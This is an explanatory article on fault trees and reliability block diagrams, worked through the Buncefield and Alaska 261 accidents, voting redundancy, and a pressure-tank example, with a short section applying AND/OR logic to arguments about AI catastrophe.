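# Fault trees and reliability block diagrams, in engineering and in arguments about AI catastrophe

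## What fault trees and reliability block diagrams are for

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a single accident or failure, called the top event, and traces it down to its possible causes. The branches meet at gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all of the gate's inputs happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. The causes at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events. A reliability block diagram shows which parts must work for a system to work, and the system works if a path of working blocks crosses the diagram. Engineers use both diagrams mostly to find out whether one failure is enough to cause an accident or whether several must happen at once.

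### Two failures, or one

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the petrol level to the control room and set off alarms, and a separate high-level switch was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically if the petrol rose too far. The gauge stuck at 3.05 the next morning. The switch also failed, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position and the contractor's staff had installed it without one, apparently taking the padlock for an anti-tampering device. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37, and the vapour exploded just after six. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. The official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, gives the failure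 of both devices as the immediate cause. If either had worked, the tank would very probably not have overflowed.

Alaska Airlines Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A single jackscrew, a threaded rod turning in a nut, moved the plane's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose at the right angle. Poor lubrication had let the threads inside the nut wear down. About 90 percent of their thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off, according to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The plane had no backup to hold the stabilizer after the threads failed.

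The probability that Tank 912 overflows is roughly the probability that both devices are out of action during the same filling, which can be far smaller than the probability of either failure alone. But thread failure is enough by itself to lose the aircraft, so the probability of losing it is at least as large as the probability that the threads fail.

The two cases also differ in their remedies. A depot manager who distrusted the gauge could have made the depot much safer by repairing the switch, and one who distrusted the switch could have done the same by repairing the gauge. On the MD-83, more grease and more frequent inspection make thread failure rarer, but that failure alone is still enough to cause an accident. Only a design change, such as adding a second device that catches the stabilizer when the threads fail, makes the accident require two failures. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*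 (2003), the US accident investigators asked for inspection intervals that give at least two chances to spot excessive wear and, if practicable, a fail-safe mechanism.

Aviation rules treat single failures as a case apart. The FAA guidance that the NTSB cites tells designers to assume the failure of any single element during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. This sits beside a numerical standard for catastrophic failure conditions, a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. So a manufacturer cannot meet the guidance just by arguing that a part is too good to break. (An FAA engineer testified that the rule did not cover the jackscrew nut, because the agency classed it as structure and not as part of a system.)

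It is not always obvious how many failures an accident required. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, told the investigators that it regarded the loss of the threads as a "multiple failure event", since the nut had two separate spirals of thread and both had to fail. The NTSB rejected this, and seems right to have done so. Both spirals carried load on every flight and wore by the same mechanism, so the second gave no protection against wear, even if it might have stopped a crack from spreading. But the nut's failure itself required both bad lubrication and an inspection schedule too sparse to catch the result. Whether an accident counts as a single failure therefore depends on the level of detail chosen, which here is the component.

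### The probability of "and" and of "or"

An event here is something that either happens or does not happen on a given trial, such as a pump failing to start when the alarm sounds. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the subject, defines an event's probability as the share of trials on which it happens as the number of trials grows without limit. A failure probability therefore means little unless the trial is specified. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* (Andrews and Lunt) distinguishes the probability that a system is in a failed state at a given moment from the probability that it has failed at least once by then. A valve that breaks every month but is always mended within the hour has a tiny probability of being broken at any given moment and a probability close to one of breaking at some point this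 year.

"A and B" happens when both events happen. To get its probability one needs a conditional probability, written P(B | A), which is the probability of B given that A has occurred. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Two events are independent if learning that one has occurred does not change the probability of the other. Then P(B | A) is just P(B), and the rule shrinks to the product rule:

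P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tank gauge is out of action on one filling in ten and a high-level switch on one in five. If the failures are independent, both are out on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of fillings, or one in fifty. The same individual failure rates give a different answer if the failures are dependent. If the switch is out on half the fillings when the gauge is out, both are out on 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of fillings. If the switch is always out when the gauge is, the answer is 0.1, the same as with no switch.

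Buncefield was close to the last of these. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, about once a week. The switch was often inoperable over its life, and at those times a stuck gauge left the tank with no automatic protection. The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, so poor practice at one firm could disable both. The switch was officially called the "independent high-level switch", but "independent" meant that it was separate equipment, not that its failures were statistically independent of the gauge's, as the product rule requires.

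The *Fault Tree Handbook* is slightly imprecise on this point. It says that if two components operate in parallel and are isolated, so that the failure of one does not affect the other, their failures are independent events. But isolation does not guarantee independence. Two pumps in separate rooms may never affect each other and still fail in the same flood, in which case learning that one has failed is strong evidence about the other.

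Dependence can also make a joint event *less* likely. The same handbook gives the example of drawing two cards from a shuffled pack without replacement. The probability of at least one ace is 0.149, and so is the probability of at least one king. Multiplying these gives 0.022 for an ace and a king, but the true probability is 0.012, because an ace uses up one of the two draws. In machinery, the worrying error is usually that the product rule gives too low a probability for failures that tend to occur together.

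"A or B" happens when at least one of the events happens, and this includes the case where both do. Adding the two probabilities counts that case twice, so one has to take it off again:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

With many events this becomes tedious, and it is easier to work out the probability that none of them happens and subtract it from one. For independent events this gives the complement rule:

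P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × …

For the invented gauge and switch, the probability that at least one has failed is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, whereas addition would give 0.30. The gap grows quickly with the number of parts. For ten independent parts, each with a failure probability of 0.1, addition gives 1, which would make at least one failure certain, but the correct figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65. If an accident required all the same ten parts to fail, joining them with "and" instead of "or", its probability would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

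### One system drawn two ways

Andrews and Lunt illustrate their method with a fire-protection system, and a simplified version is small enough to draw in full. Either a smoke detector or a heat detector can start a pump, and without the pump there is no water. The fault tree for "no water in a fire" has three basic events.

```
                 No water in a fire
                         |
                       [ OR ]
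                         |
            +------------+------------+
            |                         |
    Fire goes undetected      Pump fails to start
            |
         [ AND ]
            |
     +------+-------+
     |              |
   Smoke          Heat
  detector       detector
   fails          fails
```

The reliability block diagram for the same system has three blocks, and the system works if a path runs from left to right through working blocks.

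```
            +--[ Smoke detector ]--+
   IN ------+                      +------[ Pump ]------ OUT
            +--[ Heat detector  ]--+
```

The two detectors sit side by side in the block diagram but under an AND gate in the fault tree, because the block diagram shows what the system needs to work and the fault tree shows what makes it fail. The smoke detector *or* the heat detector is enough to start the pump, so the pair fails only if the smoke detector *and* the heat detector fail. Converting one diagram to the other always swaps "and" and "or".

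In this example, the smoke detector fails with probability 0.1, the heat detector with probability 0.2 and the pump with probability 0.05, all independently. In the fault tree, the fire goes undetected with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the top event has probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. In the block diagram, at least one detector works with probability 0.98 and the pump works with probability 0.95, so the system works with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The two results add up to one because the top event is the failure of the system.

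Like the jackscrew nut, the pump can cause the system to fail by itself, whereas the detectors, like the gauge and the switch, do so only if both fail. Replacing the smoke detector with a perfect one lowers the probability of no water only from 0.069 to 0.05, since the pump can still fail. Adding an equally reliable, independent second pump instead lowers it to about 0.022. The heat detector is the part most likely to fail, but spending money on improving it would help rather little.

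Safety engineers tend to prefer fault trees to the equivalent reliability block diagrams because failures can be easier to count than successes. Vesely and colleagues work a small example both ways. Two parallel valves operate over two phases. In each phase, at least one must open, and both must close at the end. Each valve has a probability of 0.0001 of not opening and 0.0002 of not closing, per phase. If double failures are rare enough to ignore, a single failure to open does no harm, but a failure to close brings the system down. There are four chances of that, so the probability of system failure is 0.0008. Counting successes takes more work, because it means identifying three separate ways to succeed, calculating the probability of each as a product, and adding them. The sum is 0.99919997, which gives almost the same probability of failure.

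Their other reason is that people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. They may argue about whether an aircraft that flies high but burns too much fuel is a success, but nobody disputes that one that "crashes in flames" has failed. But a fault tree covers only its own top event, and only the causes that the analyst thought credible enough to include.

### From missile launch to chemical plants

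H. Watson and A. Mearns at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis for the US Air Force, to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, dates this to about 1961, while an early Boeing description of the technique gives 1962. Dave Haasl at Boeing recognized in 1963 that the method could be used more widely, and the company then applied it to the whole Minuteman system. According to Vesely and colleagues, three trees covered the entire system, one each for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch. The first technical papers were presented at a conference in Seattle in 1965, and Boeing began using fault trees on commercial aircraft in about 1966.

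Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the probability that astronauts would reach the moon and come back alive, and found it unacceptably low. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) write in NASA's own manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, that this put the agency off quantified risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. In the meantime it relied on qualitative methods, chiefly failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and work out what would follow if each one failed. Because this method takes failures one at a time, it is good for finding a single critical part, such as a jackscrew nut, but poor for finding a dangerous combination, such as a stuck gauge behind a disabled switch. The manual makes much the same point in defending the return to numbers, arguing that combinations of likely, nearly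 harmless events are often a greater threat to safety than the rare individual disaster.

Nuclear regulators took up fault trees in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made them part of a formal risk assessment, according to the University of Idaho's *Fault trees*. A course that began the same year had trained over 200 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and contractors by 1981, when the *Fault Tree Handbook* appeared. Meanwhile, an official review group had advised the Commission to use the method more widely. Stamatelatos and colleagues date the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which seems to conflict with this earlier history unless they mean the plant operators rather than the regulator. Ericson dates the chemical industry's adoption of fault trees to the 1980s. An international standard, IEC 61025, now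 sets out the technique, according to the IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*.

### The same question about AI

Arguments about AI catastrophe raise the same question that separates Buncefield from Flight 261, which is whether disaster needs several things to go wrong together or only one. Some writers present catastrophe as needing many conditions at once. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for instance, has a series of premises that must all be true. Others present many separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Often neither side says exactly how the conditions combine, and this can matter more than the judgements about each condition. If there are six independent conditions, each with a probability of one half, and catastrophe needs all six, its probability is 1 in 64, under 2 percent. If any one of them is enough, the probability is 63 in 64, over 98 percent.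 Real arguments rarely fit either case so neatly, and conditions that concern the same technology and the same few companies are unlikely to be independent. But a reader who has only a list of conditions and their probabilities cannot tell which of the two figures is closer.

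## Series, parallel and voting arrangements in reliability block diagrams

Some systems need all of their parts to work, some need only one, and others need a number in between, like an aircraft that can stay in the air on any two of its three engines. If the parts fail independently, simple formulas give the reliability of each kind of system. These formulas answer some questions that are hard to answer by guessing, such as whether three computers taking a majority vote are more reliable than one.

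### Every part, or any part

A series system fails if any one part fails, so it works only if all of them work. Call the probability that a part works its reliability, R. For independent parts the product rule gives

R(series) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Ten blocks in series, each with a reliability of 0.99, have a combined reliability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the machine fails nearly one time in ten. According to a US Department of Defense handbook, the team behind Germany's V-1 missile developed what was probably the first reliability model, based on Eric Pieruschka's theory of how the chance of survival falls as the number of parts grows.

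A series system is never better than its worst part, and a given improvement helps most when made to that part. *Dependability Modeling* (Tröger, 2013) describes a website that needs a web server that is up 90 percent of the time, an application server that is up 95 percent and a database server that is up 99 percent. All three are up at the same time 84.6 percent of the time. Replacing the database server with an expensive one that is up 99.9 percent of the time raises this only to 85.4 percent, while replacing the web server with one that is up 95 percent of the time raises it to 89.3 percent.

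A parallel system fails only if all its parts fail. If p is the probability that a part fails, then

P(parallel system fails) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Two units that each fail with probability 0.1 fail together with probability 0.01, if their failures are independent. Parallel parts can therefore make high reliability look easy to achieve. In another of Tröger's exercises, a search engine's servers are each up only 85 percent of the time, and at least one must be up 99.999 percent of the time. This requires seven servers, since 0.15⁶ is slightly above the allowed 0.00001 and 0.15⁷ is about 0.0000017. Barring a shared cause of failure such as a power cut, seven machines that are each down for nearly two months a year would all be down together for less than a minute a year.

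### Two out of three

A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n parts work. Suppose the parts are identical and independent. The probability that one particular set of i parts works while the other n − i fail is Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such sets, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Adding up all the cases in which enough parts work gives

R(k-out-of-n) = Σ C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n.

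If k equals n, the sum has one term and becomes the series formula. If k is one, it becomes the parallel formula.

The most common case in between is two-out-of-three. The system fails if exactly two parts fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

P(two-out-of-three fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.1 this is 0.028, which is better than the 0.1 of a single part but much worse than the 0.001 of three parts in parallel. Engineers accept the higher probability of failure because some parts fail by giving a wrong answer. If one of two pumps fails, the other still moves the water, but if two computers disagree, nothing shows which is right, so a third is needed to outvote the wrong one. Computer engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy.

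The classic treatment is von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956. His idea was to feed the same information into several identical machines and take the majority's output as true. Whether this helps depends on how good the machines are. The reduction in failure probability from voting is

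p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. At p = 0.6 the voting system fails with probability 0.648. If each machine is usually wrong, then so is the majority, and more reliably.

Repeating the vote, so that three voting systems feed another voter, amplifies the effect. Starting from 0.4, the failure probability falls to 0.352, then 0.284, then 0.197, and continues towards zero. Starting from 0.6, it climbs to 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803, and continues towards one. In principle, a reliable system can therefore be built from machines that are right only slightly more than half the time. But progress is slow near the threshold, where one vote lowers a failure probability of 0.49 only to 0.485. Von Neumann credited discussions in 1951 with Brückner and Gell-Mann, then at the University of Illinois. In an interview on Web of Stories,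 one of the people who worked on the problem recalls connecting such barely adequate units in a random pattern and trying to prove that the errors would shrink exponentially.

This assumes a perfect voter, which Malaiya (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, considers reasonable if the voter is much simpler than the machines it compares. Von Neumann instead assumed that the voter gives the wrong output with probability ε. Repeated voting then cannot bring the error below roughly ε + 3ε², and if ε is one sixth or more, voting never reduces the error. If the voter errs 8 percent of the time, the final error is about 10 percent.

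Redundancy can produce reliability from very unreliable parts when a system needs only one of them to work. Two parallel pumps that each fail independently with probability 0.6 both fail with probability 0.36, and each added pump lowers the probability that all of them fail. The threshold at one half appears when a system needs several of its parts to work at once. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, therefore overstate its scope when they call it an example of a general truth that redundancy cannot produce reliability from very unreliable parts.

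### Short missions and mean life

Parts are more likely to fail on long missions than on short ones. The usual simplification is to assume a constant failure rate λ, which means that a working part has the same chance of failing in the next hour however old it is. A new part then survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and its mean life is 1/λ.

The mean life of a k-out-of-n system follows from adding up waiting times. While j parts are working, failures arrive at a rate of jλ, so the average wait for the next one is 1/(jλ). The system fails when the number of working parts drops below k. Its mean life without repair is therefore

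1/(nλ) + 1/((n − 1)λ) + … + 1/(kλ).

For a parallel pair, the mean life is 1/(2λ) + 1/λ = 3/(2λ). For a two-out-of-three arrangement, such as three computers and a voter, it is 1/(3λ) + 1/(2λ) = 5/(6λ), which is a sixth less than the mean life of a single computer, 1/λ.

Whether this counts against voting depends on the mission. The table gives failure probabilities for units with a mean life of 1,000 hours.

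| Mission length | One unit | Parallel pair | Two-out-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 100 hours | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 693 hours | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

On a ten-hour mission, a voting arrangement is more than thirty times less likely to fail than a single unit. The advantage disappears at 693 hours, when each unit has a 50% chance of having failed, and on longer missions voting is worse.

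The mean falls because a two-out-of-three system lasts only until its second failure. It survives the early loss of one unit, which makes it better on short missions. But with a constant failure rate, a few units last a very long time and pull up the average life of single units. A voting system doesn't benefit from a long-lived unit once the other two have failed. The mean falls further as units are added, and *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of course notes, gives its limit as 0.69/λ. A system with thousands of units would almost certainly survive until half of them had failed, and then almost certainly fail.

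The logic section of the Saturn V rocket's guidance computer consisted of seven modules in triplicate, with voters comparing their outputs. According to NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy*, it was about twenty times more reliable over a 250-hour mission than the same logic without triplication, and used about three and a half times as many components. On much longer missions it would have been less reliable than the untriplicated logic. One remedy is to switch off a good unit along with the first failed one, leaving a single unit running. If each unit fails at a constant rate λ and the switching never fails, this raises the mean life from 5/(6λ) to 1/(3λ) + 1/λ = 4/(3λ).

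Voting also hides the first failure, because the output stays correct. If one of the three units has already failed at launch, both of the others must work. With p = 0.1, the system then fails with probability 0.19, nearly twice as often as a single unit. For this reason, the Saturn computer had circuits that signalled any disagreement between its three channels to the ground equipment before launch.

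Redundancy helps much more when failures are found and repaired. Tröger gives the example of an array that needs three of its four disks to work, where each disk has a mean life of 1,800 hours. Without repair, the array lasts 1,050 hours on average. If replacing a failed disk takes 4.5 hours, each disk is down about 0.25 percent of the time, but the array is down only about 0.004 percent of the time.

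Where repair is impossible, a designer can triplicate smaller parts of the system. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer whose mission is as long as its mean life, so that it survives with probability 0.37. Triplicating the whole computer lowers this to 0.31. Dividing it into 60 equal modules, triplicating each one and voting after each raises it to 0.95 if the voters are perfect. This works because each module has only about a 1.7 percent chance of failing during the mission, and the computer fails only if two modules in the same group of three fail. With voters of reliability 0.999, reaching 0.95 takes 67 modules and 3.2 times the original equipment. Reliability peaks at 0.988, with about 1,000 modules and six times the equipment. Beyond that point, the risk of failure from added voters outweighs the benefit of smaller modules.

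If two parts in series each fail independently with probability 0.1, the chain fails with probability 0.19. Duplicating the whole chain reduces this to 0.19² = 0.0361. Duplicating each part separately uses the same four parts but reduces it to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan's *Statistical Theory of Reliability and Life Testing* (1975), the standard textbook on the theory, proves that duplicating parts is at least as good as duplicating the whole system in every coherent system, meaning one in which repairing a part never makes the system worse.

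### Two valves in one pipe

A reliability block diagram shows logic, so its layout need not match that of the equipment. Suppose a pipe has two shut-off valves, one after the other. In an emergency, either valve can stop the flow by closing, so the diagram for that function shows them in parallel, although the liquid passes through them in series.

```
   Stopping the flow in an emergency

            +--[ Valve 1 closes ]--+
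   IN ------+                      +------ OUT
            +--[ Valve 2 closes ]--+

   Keeping the flow going in normal use

   IN ---[ Valve 1 stays open ]---[ Valve 2 stays open ]--- OUT
```

If each of the two valves fails to close with probability 0.01, the flow fails to stop with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, a hundredth of the figure for one valve. But if each valve also closes when it should not with probability 0.02, the flow stops needlessly with probability 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, nearly twice the figure for one valve. Whether the valves are redundant therefore depends on what they are supposed to do.

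Adding a second pipe can make both failures less likely than they are with a single valve. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fuel system with two parallel lines to a motor and two valves in each line. They class a lack of fuel as catastrophic and an inability to shut it off as one grade less serious. The motor loses its fuel only if both lines close. With the invented probabilities above, the chance of that is 0.0396², or about 0.0016, compared with 0.02 for a single valve. The fuel keeps flowing when it should stop if both valves in either line stick open, which has a probability of about 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a single valve.

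In a 1963 thesis, James Stephenson, a US Air Force major, gave a procedure for finding the best arrangement of this kind for electrical parts. Such a part can fail "short", so that it always passes current, or "open", so that it never does. The parts should go in series if short failures are more likely, and in parallel if open failures are. In his example, a part fails short with probability 0.1 and open with probability 0.0004. Four parts in series work with probability 0.9983, and two such chains in parallel work with probability 0.9998.

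### Why process plants vote

Chemical plants and refineries face the two-valve problem with their automatic shutdown systems. Such a system can fail to act when the pressure is dangerously high, or it can shut the plant down for no reason, which engineers call a spurious trip. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires the specification of every safety function to include a spurious trip rate. Ye (2020) complains in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers often think only about failures to act. The method in the *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, counts both lost safety and lost production.

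Engineers write "1oo2" (one out of two) for an arrangement in which either of two channels can shut the plant down, and "2oo2" for one in which a shutdown requires both. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book on calculating failure probabilities, compares such arrangements for one example system.

| Channels that must call for a shutdown | Probability of failing to act | Probability of a spurious trip |
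|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.00103 | 0.00024 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00002 | 0.00048 |
| 2oo2 | 0.00204 | 0.000005 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00007 | 0.000016 |

Using two channels greatly reduces either dangerous failures or spurious trips, but doubles the other. Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting makes both about fifteen times less likely than they are with one channel. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, points out that 2oo3 does not beat 1oo2 on dangerous failures or 2oo2 on spurious trips. It does come close to the best result on both.

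Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting is symmetric between missed dangers and spurious trips. If k of n channels must call for a shutdown, a spurious trip takes k false alarms, so the plant keeps running as long as n − k + 1 channels give no false alarm. In a 1oo2 system, one good channel is enough to catch a danger, but both must be good to prevent a spurious trip. In a 2oo3 system, both tasks take two good channels, so the same formula, 3p² − 2p³, covers both kinds of failure. The plant is also still protected after one channel fails, because the other two continue as a 1oo2 or 2oo2 system, depending on how the first failed. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes 2oo3 as a commonly used architecture in the process industry.

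The figures in the table are worse than the independence formulas would give. For 1oo2, squaring 0.00103 gives about 0.000001, about a twentieth of the book's figure, presumably because the book allows for causes that disable both channels at once.

### The bridge

Repeatedly applying the series and parallel formulas reduces many diagrams to one block, but some do not reduce this way. Suppose, for example, that pump A feeds cooler B, pump C feeds cooler D, and a cross-pipe E lets either pump feed either cooler.

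```
            +---[ A ]---+---[ B ]---+
            |           |           |
   IN ------+         [ E ]         +------ OUT
            |           |           |
            +---[ C ]---+---[ D ]---+
```

This is a bridge network. A and B are not simply in series, because water from A can also leave through E. The four paths across (A–B, C–D, A–E–D and C–E–B) share parts, so they are not independent. If each part fails with probability 0.1, treating the paths as independent parallel units gives a failure probability of about 0.003, which is far too low.

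The solution is to ask what happens if E works and what happens if it fails, a step that Tröger calls the decomposition method. If E works, the system needs one of the two pumps and one of the two coolers, so it is two parallel pairs in series. It then works with probability (1 − 0.1²)² = 0.9801. If E fails, what remains is two separate chains in parallel, which work with probability 1 − 0.19² = 0.9639. Weighting each case by its probability gives

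R(bridge) = 0.9 × 0.9801 + 0.1 × 0.9639 = 0.978.

The bridge therefore fails with probability 0.0215. Its two cases are the same as the two ways of duplicating a chain above, with failure probabilities of 0.0199 when the cross-pipe works and 0.0361 when it has failed. An imperfect cross-pipe already provides most of the improvement, so spending money on a perfect one would only lower the failure probability from 0.0215 to 0.0199.

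The same step works for parts with unequal reliabilities and for bigger networks. Stephenson used it on an eight-part lattice, where fixing the state of one part left a bridge he had already solved. But each additional part whose state must be fixed can double the number of cases, so the method soon becomes laborious by hand.

For five equal parts of reliability r, the formula is 2r² + 2r³ − 5r⁴ + 2r⁵, which Stephenson credits to Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*. A relay is an electrically operated switch, and like a valve it can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. The bridge has the same symmetry as two-out-of-three voting, including the threshold at one half. If each kind of failure has probability 0.1 in a single relay, a bridge of five relays lowers both probabilities to 0.0215, and replacing each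 of the five with its own bridge lowers them to about 0.0009. Moore and Shannon showed that enough relays can make a circuit as reliable as one likes, however poor the relays are, provided that a relay is more likely to be closed when switched on than when switched off. Von Neumann's limit of one sixth does not apply here, because the wiring of the relays replaces the voter and the theory assumes that the wires never fail.

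## How a fault tree is built from an accident down to its causes

The formulas for series, parallel and voting systems are useful only once an analyst knows how the parts of a system combine. To learn this, the analyst starts with the accident and works backwards in small steps until the remaining causes are simple enough that they don't need to be broken down further. According to Vesely and colleagues, engineers at first considered this an art, but soon realized that successful trees all followed the same basic rules.

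### Choosing the accident and the edges of the system

The description of a top event has to state what goes wrong and when. "Pump failure" is too vague because it could mean that the pump does not start, stops too early or starts when it shouldn't, and these have different causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend defining a system's success before defining its failure. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that at least two pumps stop before the 12 hours are up or never start. For a crewed rocket, the loss of the vehicle, the loss of the crew and the loss of the mission each need a separate tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that analysts define the top event wrongly surprisingly often because they do not check it with the decision-maker.

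The analyst also has to decide how much equipment to include. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, the analysis of a telephone can stop at the instrument if the bell is too quiet, but has to include the cables outside the house if there is static on the line. The tree leaves out anything beyond the chosen boundary, however likely it is to cause the accident.

A second boundary sets the level of detail. Analysts usually stop at the level where failure data exist, so the failure of a pump may be a basic event even though the pump has hundreds of parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues go into more detail when two parts might depend on the same thing, such as a power supply, because a coarser tree would treat them as independent.

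### One step at a time

For each event, the analyst looks for its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. "Immediate" means one step back from the event. The causes must be enough to produce the event, and there must be no other way for it to happen. The analyst puts them under an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or under an AND gate if it takes all of them. A single cause needs no gate.

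Suppose no water comes out of a kitchen tap. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, then either the next valve upstream is blocked or no water is reaching that valve, and so on. An analyst who started by writing down that the water company had cut off the supply would miss every blocked valve and burst pipe in between.

Vesely and colleagues suggest checking that each input to an OR gate is a more specific version of the event above it. "The valve is closed", for instance, divides into "closed by a hardware fault", "closed by human error" and "closed for testing". If an input is instead a separate event that leads to the one above, an AND gate is probably missing. "The operator forgets to stop the pump" does not belong directly under "the tank overflows" if the tank has an automatic cut-off, because the cut-off must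 fail too.

They also want the analyst to list all the inputs to a gate before tracing the causes of any of them, and to write down an event between each gate and the next. They see a gate connected directly to another gate as a sign that the analyst may not fully understand the system.

### The ways a part can go wrong

Some events can consist of the failure of a single component, such as "the valve stays open". The analyst puts an OR gate under such an event and looks for three kinds of fault. A primary fault happens under conditions the component was built to withstand, as when a bad weld makes a tank burst below its rated pressure. A secondary fault happens under conditions the component was not built for, as when the same tank bursts above its rated pressure. In a command fault, the component is sound but does the wrong thing because it received a wrong signal or none. Vesely and colleagues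 give the example of a drawbridge that suddenly rises because the attendant operated it at the wrong moment. The pipeline valves at Buncefield also had a command fault, staying open because no signal came from the high-level switch.

Other events, such as "power stays on the motor for too long", are not failures of any one component. For these, the analyst again looks for the immediate causes and joins them with whichever kind of gate fits.

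A lucky extra failure can also prevent an accident. If a pump runs on and threatens to burst a tank, its motor might burn out just in time. Under what Vesely and colleagues call the "No Miracles" rule, the analyst ignores this possibility and assumes that a part works normally if its normal working lets the accident proceed. This makes the estimated probability too high, but usually not by much. If the motor burned out in time in one case out of a thousand, ignoring this would raise the estimate by about 0.1 percent. The rule does not apply to a part whose normal working would stop the accident, such as an automatic cut-off. The analyst has to include the failure of that part in the tree, under an AND gate.

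### The pressure tank

The best-known worked example in the *Fault Tree Handbook* is a pump that fills a tank to its working pressure in 60 seconds. A pressure switch then opens and cuts the current to the coil of a relay, K2, whose contacts open and stop the pump. When the tank drains, the pressure switch closes and the cycle starts again.

An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a switch, S1, which closes another relay, K1. K1 then holds itself closed and feeds current through the pressure switch to K2. A timer opens K1 after 60 seconds of continuous pumping, in case the pressure switch sticks closed. The tank has no relief valve.

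The top event is a tank rupture after pumping starts. Vesely and colleagues ignore faults in the pipes and wires, and the only secondary fault they pursue is a rupture from too much pumping. A rupture can be a component failure, so the first gate is an OR gate. The tank bursts either at a pressure it should withstand or because the pump has run for more than 60 seconds. There is no command fault, since a tank does not respond to signals.

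Strictly speaking, the second of these requires both the pump to run too long and the tank to give way. The handbook draws this as an INHIBIT gate, a form of AND gate in which one input is a condition. But under the No Miracles rule, the tank always gives way when the pump runs too long, so the condition can be dropped. The next steps need no gates. The pump runs too long because its motor does, the motor runs because it has power, and it has power because K2 stays closed.

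K2 can stay closed because its contacts have welded together (a primary fault) or because current is still flowing to its coil (a command fault). Current keeps flowing to the coil only if the pressure switch stays closed and current still reaches that switch, so these two events go under an AND gate. Current still reaches the pressure switch if S1 sticks closed, K1 sticks closed or the timer fails to open.

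```
       Tank ruptures after pumping starts
                        |
                      [ OR ]
                        |
            +-----------+-----------+
            |                       |
     Tank bursts at          K2 stays closed
     normal pressure          for over 60 s
                                    |
                                  [ OR ]
                                    |
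                        +-----------+-----------+
                        |                       |
                  K2's contacts           Current stays
                  weld together           on K2's coil

|

[ AND ]

|
                                    +-----------+-----------+
                                    |                       |
                             Pressure switch          Current still
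                              sticks closed          reaches switch

|

[ OR ]

|

+-------------+-------------+

|             |             |

S1 sticks     K1 sticks    Timer fails

closed        closed        to open
```

The handbook assigns a failure probability of 0.000005 to the tank, 0.00003 each to K1, K2 and S1, and 0.0001 each to the pressure switch and the timer. If the failures are independent, the bottom OR gate has a probability of about 0.00016. Multiplying by 0.0001 for the pressure switch gives 0.000000016 for the AND gate. Adding K2 and the tank gives about 0.000035 for the top event. (The handbook prints 0.000034, apparently by mistake.) The welding of K2 accounts for 86 percent of this and the tank for 14 percent. The failures below the AND gate together contribute less than 0.1 percent.

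The timer protects against a stuck pressure switch, but neither the timer nor the switch helps if K2's contacts have welded together, because both work by cutting the current to K2's coil. Vesely and colleagues often set this system as a classroom exercise, and the most common mistake was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. Students who did this missed K2, which accounts for six-sevenths of the probability of a rupture.

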